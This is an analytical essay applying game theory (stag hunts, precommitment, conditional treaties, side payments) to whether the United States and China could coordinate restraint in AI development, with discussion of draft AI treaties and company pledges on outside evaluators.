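In *Calculating Credibility*, Daryl Press studied the European crises of the 1930s, the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He found that leaders judged whether a threat was credible by the other side's current power and interests, not its past conduct. German leaders in the 1930s, for example, believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and Press argues that they dismissed such threats once the balance had shifted towards Germany.

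*What American Credibility Myth?*, in War on the Rocks, replies that a state's record matters more before a crisis, when leaders have less direct evidence of how an opponent will respond. For instance, American conduct in the 1999 Kosovo War strengthened Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would not risk heavy casualties to remove him.

Much of this dispute concerns threats, whereas an AI agreement rests on promises of restraint. A leader can count a rival's tanks to judge whether it can carry out a threat, but has no similar way to tell whether it would prefer joint restraint to racing alone. The rival's record may therefore be more useful here than in Press's cases. His findings are still a warning, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake may pay little attention to how its rival behaved when the stakes were lower.

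Downs and Jones take a position between the two, arguing that a state has many reputations rather than one because the pressures that make an agreement harder or easier to keep differ from treaty to treaty. A recession, for example, may make it harder for a state to repay its loans without affecting whether it complies with a pesticide agreement. A breach should lower expectations only for agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state that breaks a major agreement is therefore likely to break minor ones exposed to the same pressures, but breaking a minor agreement is weak evidence that it would break a major one.

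The main evidence for this view is that a state often keeps some of its treaties much better than others. Downs and Jones also find almost no examples in the literature of a breach in one field, such as the environment, damaging a state's reputation in every other field. When the United States threatened to keep China out of the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, it did not oppose China's participation in arms or environmental agreements. Downs and Jones see the threat as an attempt to pressure China, not as a sign that Washington expected China to break trade rules.

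### Which records matter for AI?

By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing can learn little about AI restraint from each other's conduct under fishing or tariff agreements. Their record on arms control is better evidence, because it involves a similar temptation to gain a military advantage. But a state with a clean record may simply not have been caught cheating. The Soviet Union, for example, secretly developed biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

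The most relevant record would come from AI agreements themselves, but states would learn least about each other from the agreements that are easiest to keep. Even an opportunist would have little reason to avoid the planned incident channel, so using it properly would be weak evidence, like keeping the promise that opportunists keep 90% of the time. A step would be more informative if it hurt a state that was trying to win the race. For example, each government might delay one large training run by several months or let the other's inspectors into a data centre. If one government cheated, the other would suffer a real but probably not fatal loss.

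Downs and Jones expect partners to test new states and new regimes with modest agreements before making important ones. Under Kydd's theory, the test works only if the modest agreement is demanding enough to tempt an opportunist to break it.

### What happens when the government changes?

According to Brewster, how easily a state can repair its reputation after a breach depends on what the breach reflects. If it reflects the policy of one administration, the next can repair the damage fairly easily. If it reflects what voters will support, repair may take several elections. If it reflects the constitution, for instance because the executive has a free hand in foreign affairs, the reputation may hardly change. Other states can then use the reputation to predict what the state will do, but it gives the government little incentive to keep its agreements.

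A good record loses value in the same way. Suppose two kept promises have raised the belief in a rival to 0.94, and then a new government takes office. There is a 70% chance that it has the same goals as the old one. If it doesn't, the old record is irrelevant and the starting belief of 0.6 applies. The new belief is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is below the threshold again. In this example, coordination continues only if the chance of unchanged goals is at least 80%.

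Elections also weaken the threat of losing future cooperation. A government with two years left has less reason to worry about its country's reputation in ten years, and Brewster argues that political parties only partly make it look further ahead, because they have to win elections too. Leaders who don't face elections aren't necessarily more patient, since one who fears a coup may think only about the near future. So a long-serving leader in Beijing may have more to gain from a good reputation than an American president near the end of a term, but only if he feels secure.

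### Is there enough time?

Rapid progress in AI would weaken both the threat of lost cooperation and learning. If governments think that one side could soon gain a permanent lead, they expect fewer rounds. If the chance of another round falls from 90% to 50%, the trust threshold in the repeated game rises from 27% to 70%. If both sides know that a round is the last, the threat has no force, and only a state that prefers joint restraint has a reason to keep its word.

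Learning also takes time. If each promise takes a year to keep and check, two informative promises take two years and fifteen uninformative ones take fifteen. The stakes may grow in the meantime. When trust is 60%, a first step worth half of the second round's stakes can separate the types. But if more powerful systems make the second round ten times as important, the same step is worth only 5% of the new stakes, and an opportunist would restrain at first in order to cheat later. To be informative, the first step would then have to be worth at least 3.5 times the second round's original value, and governments may have nothing that large to offer at that stage.

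Governments could build a reputation faster by making several demanding promises at once, such as delaying a training run, admitting inspectors and sharing test results. Keeping each promise would be separate evidence of trustworthiness only if an opportunist had a different reason to break each one. If a rival kept them all only because it wanted relief from export controls, its record would be little better evidence of its intentions than a single kept promise.

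## Can precommitment bring about coordination?

Precommitment can work where there is no time to build a reputation, because a rival can respond to a step a state has already taken instead of guessing what that state will do. This can end a race even between states that don't trust each other, as long as the step binds the state that takes it. Governments find it hard to bind themselves because no higher authority can enforce their promises.

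Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player can gain by giving up some of its options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Schelling wrote mostly about bargaining and threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises.

### Moving first

Suppose State A restrains first, State B can see this, and A can't go back to racing. B then gets 9 from restraint and 8 from racing, so it restrains too. If A raced instead, B would race as well, because that gives B 7 rather than 0. A therefore gets 9 from restraining and 7 from racing. When both states had to choose at once, each needed to be 87.5% sure that the other would restrain, but B no longer needs that confidence because it can see that A already has.

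Precommitment by state A works only if state B can see A's step and A can't reverse it. If B can't see the step, B is in the same position as when the two states choose at the same time. If A can reverse the step without penalty, B has only A's word that it won't.

A carries all the remaining risk. B may be an opportunist with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which gets 10 from racing alone and 9 from joint restraint. Let r be the probability of this. A state that leads gets 9 if B is an assurance type and 0 if B is an opportunist. If nobody leads and both race, A gets 7. Leading is better when

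9(1 − r) > 7, or r < 2/9.

A can therefore accept a chance of up to about 22% that B is an opportunist. With simultaneous choices, it could accept at most a 12.5% chance that B would race for any reason, including B's own doubts about A. In the general notation, r must be below (R−P)/(R−S). This formula includes the benefit of ending the race, R−P, which the trust threshold did not.

| Game | Highest acceptable chance that B races, if both choose at once | Highest acceptable chance that B is an opportunist, if A leads |
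|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's two hunters | 25% | 25% |
| Standard example | 12.5% | 22% |
| Lone restrainer gets 5 | 33% | 50% |
| A race is worth only 1 to each side | 50% | 89% |
| Chance of disaster is 5% with one racer, 10% with two | 12% | 40% |

A first move also stops doubt from spreading. In the arms race example based on Baliga and Sjöström's model, 95% of states were assurance types, yet they all raced because they feared each other. If one state could restrain first, 95% of followers would do the same. The leader would face a 5% chance of losing 12, an expected loss of 0.6, which 94% of states would rather accept than race.

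An irreversible first move is harder to identify in AI. A government that pauses its most advanced projects can restart them later, and the only permanent loss is time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. On that estimate, a three-month pause would use up about half the American lead and still leave China unsure whether the United States would resume development in the fourth month.

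The pressure to end a pause would also grow as the lead shrank. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a laboratory version of an AI race turned to unsafe development.

### Promises that take effect together

A conditional commitment removes the leader's risk. State A binds itself to restrain if State B binds itself too, and remains free to race until B does. If both states race whenever there is no agreement, the choice of whether to sign looks like this:

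| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
| **A does not sign** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

Signing a conditional commitment, which binds A only if B signs too, can never make A worse off, whatever A believes about B. An opportunist would also sign, because a binding agreement rules out its favourite outcome of racing alone, and it prefers the 9 points from coordinating to the 7 from both racing. Conditional commitments can therefore solve a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. To deter the opportunist from cheating, the penalty only has to exceed the 1 point it would gain.

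*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* explains that a commitment changes what the receiver expects because the sender would lose something by breaking its word. A third party can impose a heavier penalty than a damaged reputation and spare the victim the burden of punishing the offender. Two companies can use a court for this, but two great powers have no equivalent.

Each state's promise to restrain its AI development should be conditional on the other state making the same commitment, so that both promises come into force together. If each state promises to restrain development only once the other has done so, each waits for the other and both keep racing.

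Two governments can bind themselves at the same time by exchanging ratifications on an agreed day. A treaty with more members can have a minimum participation clause, which sets how many states must ratify before the limits bind any of them. States can then join one at a time over several years without any of them having to limit its AI development alone. An assurance contract adds a deadline and a third party that holds the participants' pledges. The third party enforces the pledges if enough participants have made them by the deadline and cancels them otherwise. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this arrangement when they collect money only for projects that reach their target.

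In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) designed a similar scheme for Internet companies, which would all benefit from safer ways of routing data but gain little by adopting them alone. Each company can vote for adoption. If all of them do, their votes become binding, and any company that fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. If one company doesn't vote, the others owe nothing. The scheme needs someone who can measure the costs, check who has adopted and collect the penalties.

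Nobody voting is still an equilibrium under such a scheme, since a single extra vote changes nothing. Avramopoulos considers this equilibrium weak because voting does no harm either. But a government may suffer politically at home for signing a treaty that then fails. If that loss is 0.5 in the standard example, signing is worthwhile only if the other state is at least 20% likely to sign, which is still much lower than the original threshold of 87.5%.

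Setting the participation threshold involves a trade-off. If an agreement among five states needs all five, no state risks holding back while another races, but any one of them can block the agreement. If four are enough, the fifth can stay out and keep racing while the other four are bound to hold back. Naming the states that must join may work better, because an AI agreement among forty countries would achieve little without the United States and China. But an agreement between those two alone might not last. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

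### Commitment in the laboratory and in models

Commitment can also build up gradually during a negotiation. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested this in the kind of game in which the Texas students failed to reach the best outcome, where earnings depend on the lowest choice in the group. Players communicated before the game, and what they said became more binding as they went along. In theory, this makes the best outcome for the group the only equilibrium, whereas ordinary talk leaves the bad equilibrium possible. In the experiment, gradual commitment significantly increased players' earnings and produced more efficient results than several kinds of non-binding communication.

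Gradual commitment might help states coordinate. Suppose two states each post an intended action and take turns revising it until a deadline, when the postings become binding. If the state with the last turn is an assurance type, it will copy whatever the other has posted. The other state foresees this and posts restraint. If neither knows which turn will be its last, bluffing also becomes risky, because a state that posts restraint only to deceive may end up bound by it. Governments could try something similar by placing their AI chips under joint monitoring in batches.

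#### The cost of arranging an agreement

The games so far treat commitments as free, but governments have to negotiate and draft them and pay inspectors. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have studied these costs in evolutionary models, in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) found that prior commitments can support substantial cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost of arranging them stays within certain limits.

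The prisoner's dilemma version of the standard example shows where such limits come from. Suppose "proposers" offer agreements, show restraint only under an agreement, and lose ε from their payoff when the other player accepts. Two proposers who meet share this loss. Proposers compete with three other kinds of player.

- Free-riders accept agreements and keep them, but never propose any. A free-rider gets 9 from meeting a proposer, who gets only 9 − ε. When two free-riders meet, nobody proposes and both get 7. If half the players follow each strategy, proposers earn more only if ε is below 4/3, which is two-thirds of the 2 points that joint restraint is worth.
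- Cheats accept agreements and then race, so they have to compensate the victim. With ε at 1, proposers outperform them only if the compensation is more than 4.75.
- Refusers reject every agreement. They do worse than proposers as long as ε is below 4.

The limit for refusers falls from 4 to 4/3 if proposers have to pay before they know whether the other player will accept. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* compares these two arrangements and notes that players who can cheaply find out whether the other side wants an agreement need to pay for one only when it does. Governments could use unofficial talks to find this out before either side faces the political consequences of a formal offer.

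Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) point out in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* that free-riding on other people's efforts to arrange an agreement becomes common when the agreement is too expensive or too weakly enforced. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) reached similar conclusions in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* for firms that do best by choosing different technologies. The agreement had to be cheap to arrange, and the compensation for breaking it had to be large. The firm that took the less profitable technology also needed a share of the other's gain.

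#### Safety pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a race between AI developers. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work is slower and costs more. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and developers that tie share it. But a developer that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

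If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the equations give four ranges of risk.

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Type of game | What developers tend to do without pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both do better if both work unsafely | Work unsafely |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Work unsafely |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt in which unsafe work is risk-dominant | Work unsafely |
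| Above 78% | Stag hunt in which safe work is risk-dominant | Work safely |

Han and colleagues then let developers in their model pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer who keeps it can punish one who doesn't by slowing the offender down, but this also slows the punisher. In the middle range of risk, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word and punish cheats, but work unsafely if the other developer refuses to pledge, which keeps refusers from exploiting them. When punishment slows the punisher nearly as much as the offender, some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution works about as well.

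Voluntary pledges had another advantage over a rule that punishes all unsafe work. When the risk was low, developers could openly decline to pledge and take chances that made both of them better off on average, which the rule prevented.

That advantage depends on the model's assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer who took the risk, which many people worried about AI would reject. If a disaster could also harm everyone else, an open refusal to pledge would be much less benign. The model also describes a population of 100 developers who copy one another's successes, so it poorly describes two governments that may make only one decision. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises such work more broadly for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context.

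### Draft treaties and the problem of who judges

Anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty. It is much harder to establish that an AI system has become too dangerous, and two of the most developed proposals for AI treaties depend on such a judgement.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Companies could keep developing AI, but national AI safety institutes would test a system at intervals once the computing power used to train it passed a threshold. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused.

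Making a restriction conditional makes it easier to sign, because governments would be agreeing to something that might never apply, and they could agree before knowing whose project it would stop. But the restriction would take effect when a government's leading project looked most powerful, and that government would be responsible for stopping it.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would begin with a halt. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4×10^24. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. A council, initially made up of the United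 States and China, would govern the agreement.

The two proposals therefore treat missing evidence in opposite ways. The conditional treaty starts a pause when there is a finding of danger, while the other draft ends its halt only when development is safe enough. If nobody can show that a system is either safe or dangerous, the first would let development continue and the second would keep it halted. Scholefield and colleagues are not entirely clear about this, however, since they also say that the institutes should be convinced that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

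Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model in February 2026 after concluding that they could not fully rule out certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits set for ruling out the next level of risk from automated AI research, so the company surveyed 16 employees, who decided that the model probably was not capable enough to reach that level. A treaty that blocked models only after a clear finding of danger would have allowed the release, but one that required the danger to be ruled out first might have stopped it.

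Another difficulty is that the judges may favour their own country. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on systems built in their own country. The United States and China would then each have to accept the other country's verdicts on that country's own systems. When they wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Either government would have a motive to declare the other's project dangerous if that alone could stop it, but requiring both to agree would let each protect its own project.

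Governments could reduce these disputes by deciding in advance what result would count as proof. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade almost anyone. His example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be harder to dispute than a general judgement about risk, but it would cover only one danger and might come too late.

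Both proposals depend on the United States and China taking part. The provisions that Scholefield and colleagues list do not include the number of ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force. A clause delaying the treaty's duties until both powers had ratified it would protect whichever ratified first. Scher and colleagues also outline a version that builds up to the full agreement in stages, similar to the gradual commitment in the laboratory experiments.

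### Pledges between companies

AI companies have also tried making first moves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", common safety standards and international coordination. Anthropic said it would admit such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "we will do the same", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

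On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

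Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

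OpenAI has a point about standards, but their absence also made the pledge weak. Nobody had defined "employee-like access", set a date or chosen a judge, so OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as matching Anthropic. Anthropic's programme has also drawn criticism. Its first evaluator is Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that companies should not choose evaluators with whom they do other significant business.

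The exchange shows that a first move can bring a quick reply. It is weaker evidence that a rival would match a pause, because a company gives up far less by admitting a few evaluators than by stopping work on its best models.

A company could instead promise to pause only if its competitors do. This would protect it from falling behind, but if each company waited for the others, none would ever have to pause. The companies would need to commit jointly to a limit they could all measure. Critics have already called the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel, so governments might first have to permit such a deal.

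OpenAI has proposed a measure that could help bring about coordination. In November 2026, it published its models' perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Publication was a first step that the company can't take back, though it did not slow any of OpenAI's work. Sam Altman hoped that the field could agree on common limits.

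thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* explains that perplexity has serious gaps as a measure. It covers only the first stage of training, and differences in how companies process text make their scores hard to compare. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little by this measure, although they were almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, most of which came from later stages of training.

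### States can change their minds

No court can make a great power stay in a treaty. Suppose two states have signed a conditional commitment, but each sees a probability x that the other will break out while it is still restraining itself. Signing is then worth 9(1 − x), compared with 7 for a race, so it is better than racing only if x is below 2/9. A state that moves first faces the same limit. A conditional commitment therefore removes the leader's risk only to the extent that it is binding.

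A treaty that lets members leave after giving notice may be safer than one that forbids them to leave but can't stop them. Suppose a warning gives the remaining state enough time to restart its own projects, so that its payoff is 5 instead of 0. It can then accept a 50% chance that its partner will leave. Physical controls can also provide a warning. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a government that wanted to break out of the agreement would have to misuse chips in monitored facilities, remove them, or secretly assemble new ones.

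A government can also write an agreement into domestic law, so that its leader needs a legislative vote to withdraw. This may reassure a rival that worries about the next president, though a later legislature can repeal the law. More rigid commitments would be more convincing, but fewer governments would sign them, since nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years.

### The same power can serve threats

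A state that can bind itself to restraint may also be able to bind itself to racing. In the standard example it has no reason to, because the first state to commit gets 9 if it commits to restraint and 7 if it commits to racing. In chicken, where each state wants to do the opposite of the other, the first state to commit does better by committing to racing.

For example, suppose each state would lose 100 in a disaster, and the probability of disaster is 5% if one state races and 15% if both do. A state that races alone also gains a prize of 8, a state that falls behind loses 5, and joint restraint is worth 0 to each. A state that races alone then expects 8 − 5 = 3, and its restrained rival expects −5 − 5 = −10. If both race, each expects −15. A state that visibly commits to racing can therefore force its rival to hold back, because the rival prefers −10 to −15. If both states commit to racing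 at the same time, each expects −15, the worst outcome for both.

Building huge data centres could serve as such a commitment, because much of the spending is irreversible. But a government that thinks it is in a game of chicken may expect its rival to give way, while the rival thinks it is in a stag hunt and responds by racing.

Threats to punish cheating can also support an agreement. Scher and colleagues' plan includes sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous projects. But if a threat fails to deter a nuclear power, the state that made it must choose between a dangerous confrontation and backing down.

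Commitments can even prevent an agreement that both sides want. In the earlier example of a joint AI project, each government wanted 60% of the benefits but might have accepted 40% rather than race. Each could try to win the argument by passing a law that forbids it to accept less than 60%. If both did so, neither could legally accept the other's plan.

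## Can side payments bring about coordination?

Side payments can make restraint the better choice even for a state that doubts its rival will hold back. In a stag hunt, a believable promise to pay may be enough, without any money being paid. Each state can still race, but the promise changes what it gains by racing or loses by holding back.

Governments could use payments to insure a state against being the only one to show restraint, to reward it for restraint, or to compensate it if it gains less than others from an agreement. Insurance costs the least of the three when it works, but it is hard to make believable when the stakes are as high as they may be in AI.

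### Insurance against being left alone

Suppose that, in the standard example, a state that races alone must pay k to the state that held back. The lone restrainer then gets k instead of 0, and the lone racer gets 8 − k instead of 8. The trust threshold becomes (7 − k)/8. If k is 4, a state needs to be only 37.5% sure of its rival's restraint, compared with 87.5% without the payment.

If a third party pays the 4 instead, the racer keeps its 8 and the threshold falls only to 75%. The payment still compensates the victim, but it no longer makes racing alone less attractive.

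Rewards for restraint can lower the threshold too, but somebody has to pay them when they succeed.

| Payment | Trust threshold | Threshold if k = 4 | Cost if both restrain and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone racer pays k to its victim | (7 − k)/8 | 37.5% | 0 |
| A third party pays k to a lone restrainer | (7 − k)/(8 − k) | 75% | 0 |
| A third party pays k to any state that restrains | (7 − k)/8 | 37.5% | 8 |
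| A third party pays k to each state if both restrain | 7/(8 + k) | 58% | 8 |

A payment from the racer also removes Aumann's objection that a state would promise restraint even if it meant to race. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 8. If it had to pay that rival 4, it would keep only 4, less than the 7 it would get if both raced, so it would have no reason to make a false promise. Any payment above 1 is enough to remove the objection. Insurance from a third party doesn't remove it, because the racer still gets 8.

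Who pays also matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone racer gets 10. If the racer must pay 4 to its victim, the game becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of one half. If a third party pays the victim instead, a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 10 by racing and 9 by holding back, so it races.

#### Promises that cost nothing

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how little an outsider can spend to influence players' choices in a game using only promises of payment. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone, but it can see what the players do, and they trust it to pay what it promises.

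In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user gets 6 from having the fast provider to itself and 4 from having the slow one to itself. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does best with the fast provider and the second with the slow one, so they choose different providers and the outsider owes nothing.

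In general, the least an outsider must pay to secure an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone. This sum is zero if the outcome is an equilibrium, as joint restraint is in the standard example. In that example, the outsider can promise slightly more than 7 to any state that restrains while its rival does not. Restraint is then better for each state whatever its rival does, so both restrain and the outsider pays nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state could gain 1 by breaking away, so the outsider would have to pay 2 even if both restrained.

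Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the standard example, so an outsider could also secure it without paying anything. The outsider would only have to promise slightly more than 1 to a state that raced alone. This promise can be much smaller than the one needed to secure mutual restraint, which makes it easier to believe.

Avramopoulos designed an insurance scheme for the same Internet companies as his voting scheme. In a two-company version, each company gains 10 if both adopt a new technology, loses 1 if it adopts alone, and gets 0 if it doesn't adopt. An insurer charges a premium of 0.1 and pays 1.2 to an insured company that adopts alone. A company that buys insurance and adopts therefore gets 0.1 if the other doesn't adopt and 9.9 if it does, which is better than not adopting in either case. Once each company realises this about the other, it can expect the other to adopt, so both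 adopt without buying insurance.

The reasoning takes two steps, and a company can buy the policy if it doubts the other can follow them. But the insurer has to set aside enough money to pay out, even if it expects to pay nothing. Avramopoulos thinks this may make insurance less attractive in practice than voting.

#### Who could insure a great power?

For two AI powers, the insurer's budget is a serious obstacle. Full insurance in the standard example must be worth 7, the same as a state gets from a joint race. No fund or neutral government could plausibly promise the United States or China that much compensation for falling behind in AI. An outsider that could promise only 4 would leave the threshold at 75%.

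A promise to pay from the rival would do more, but a rival that had won a decisive lead could refuse to pay, and the victim might be unable to force it. Each side would therefore have to hand over the money beforehand, for example by depositing assets with a neutral holder that would give them to the victim. The deposits would also have to be large compared with the prize for racing alone. As insurance, a state might prefer a reserve of advanced chips in a third country to money, because the chips would help it catch up if it fell behind.

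The Brown University students generally cooperated more when the threshold was lower, which suggests that insurance could matter a great deal. But the threshold varied because the games had different payoffs, so no student had to trust a promise to pay.

Temporary help may not produce lasting cooperation. Most of the Texas students stopped cooperating soon after cooperation became risky again. They played in large groups, and two states might keep cooperating for longer, but a government that funds a short trial of restraint should not assume that the restraint will continue after the funding ends.

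### Paying states one at a time

An insurance payout depends on what several states do. If the contract with each state can depend only on that state's own conduct, an outsider who wants all of them to show restraint has to spend more than with insurance. Economists call one approach to such contracts "divide and conquer". *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when the payer must offer every party the same contract, and *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) describes a general form of divide-and-conquer offers.

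The first party is offered enough to accept whatever the others do. The second is offered enough to accept given that the first will, and so on. In the standard example, an outsider could pay State A 7 to restrain. A then loses nothing by restraining, even if B races. B can see that A will restrain, so it restrains without payment, because restraining gives it 9 and racing gives it 8. The outsider spends 7, whereas fully credible insurance would have cost it nothing.

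With more states, the payments can shrink as the coalition grows. Suppose five states are racing, and each gains 7 more by racing than by restraining itself if none of the other four restrains. This advantage falls to 5 if one other state restrains, 3 if two do and 1 if three do. If all four do, restraint is better by 1. An outsider can pay 7 to the first state, 5 to the second, 3 to the third, 1 to the fourth and nothing to the fifth, for a total of 16. If it had to offer every state the same terms, it would need to pay each 7, or 35 in all, to rule out the race.

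Chan also finds that, for a public good (something that benefits people whether or not they contribute), the payer should approach those who value it least first and those who value it most last. For an AI agreement, this would mean paying the governments least worried about disaster to join first. The most worried would join last and receive little or nothing, so governments would have a reason to hide how worried they are. Chan's model avoids this problem by assuming that the payer knows everyone's payoffs.

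The offers also have to be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if they are private and a party that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others were offered. So a secret payment to State A would do little to reassure State B. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) showed that a payer can achieve an efficient outcome if its deal with each party can depend on messages from the others. The payer must threaten anyone who deviates with the harshest available punishment, which is a demanding requirement when the parties are great powers.

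### When the states make the offers themselves

Two great powers may have no trusted outsider and have to make offers to each other. Each will then try to use its offers to improve its own position. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) finds that the result is often inefficient, even when the players know all the payoffs and can make binding promises at no cost.

In the main example, two players can each pay 5 to provide a unit of something they both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. The table shows their payoffs under different offers, with the first player's payoff listed first.

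| | No offers | Each offers 2 for the other's contribution | First player changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only the first contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only the second contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each player offers the other 2 for contributing, both can contribute and neither gains by stopping. But these offers do not last, because the first player gains by instead promising the second 1.1 for every contribution that either player makes. The first player then does better by not contributing, and the second contributes alone for a payoff of 0.1. The first player's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

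Jackson and Wilkie found an exact test for whether an equilibrium of a two-player game survives when both players can offer side payments. Each player must get at least as much from the equilibrium as that player could secure as the only one able to make offers. In one of their games, an efficient equilibrium that pays each player 2 fails this test, because either player could secure 3 by using payments to change the other's choice.

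The standard example passes this test. If only State A could make offers, it would promise to pay B slightly more than 7 if B restrained while A raced. Both would then restrain, and A would get 9, the highest payoff in the game. The same is true of B. Joint restraint survives because it gives each state 9, while joint racing is ruled out because it gives each only 7. In this game, the states can insure each other without an outsider, provided their promises are binding.

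Offers can also support joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma version under Jackson and Wilkie's conditions. Each state promises to pay the other 1 if it races alone, which removes the gain from cheating. The contribution game has a worse outcome because a lone contributor loses only 1, so one player can pay the other a small amount to contribute alone. A similar problem could arise in AI if one state could afford to pay its rival to stay out of the race while continuing to race itself.

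According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players can preserve more efficiency, in a certain sense, by taking turns making offers than by making them at the same time.

#### Compensating the state that gains less

Suppose that joint restraint is worth 12 to State A but only 6 to State B, and the other payoffs are those of the standard example. If A restrains, B gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If A races, B gets 7 by racing and 0 by restraining. B therefore races whatever A does. If A pays B 3 when both restrain, each gets 9 from joint restraint, as in the standard example. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals had a fund that similarly compensated poorer countries for complying. But even with the payment, each state does better by restraining only if the probability that the other will restrain is above 7/8, so they still need a reason to trust each other.

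States also have to agree on the size of the payment. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which cooperation gives the first player 10 and the second −3, while both get 0 in the existing equilibrium. If they choose different actions, each loses 2. Both would gain from cooperating if the first player paid the second 6. However, once both are cooperating, a payment of 1 is enough to stop the second player from breaking away. If the first player has no reason to offer more, the second ends up with −2, which is worse than the 0 it got in the original equilibrium.

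Geffner and colleagues solve this by having players make their promises in small steps, with a fixed limit on how much each player can promise per round. After each round, everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to continue. A single vote against ends the process, and the players then play the game with all the promises made so far. In the example, the first player promises 1 more in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs from cooperation to 4 and 3. If the promises stop early, the players return to the old equilibrium and both get 0.

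The cap on each step matters because one large promise could destroy the equilibrium that serves as the punishment. With small steps, players can always fall back on it. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, this process can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as every player does better than in the original equilibrium. Mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma version meets that condition.

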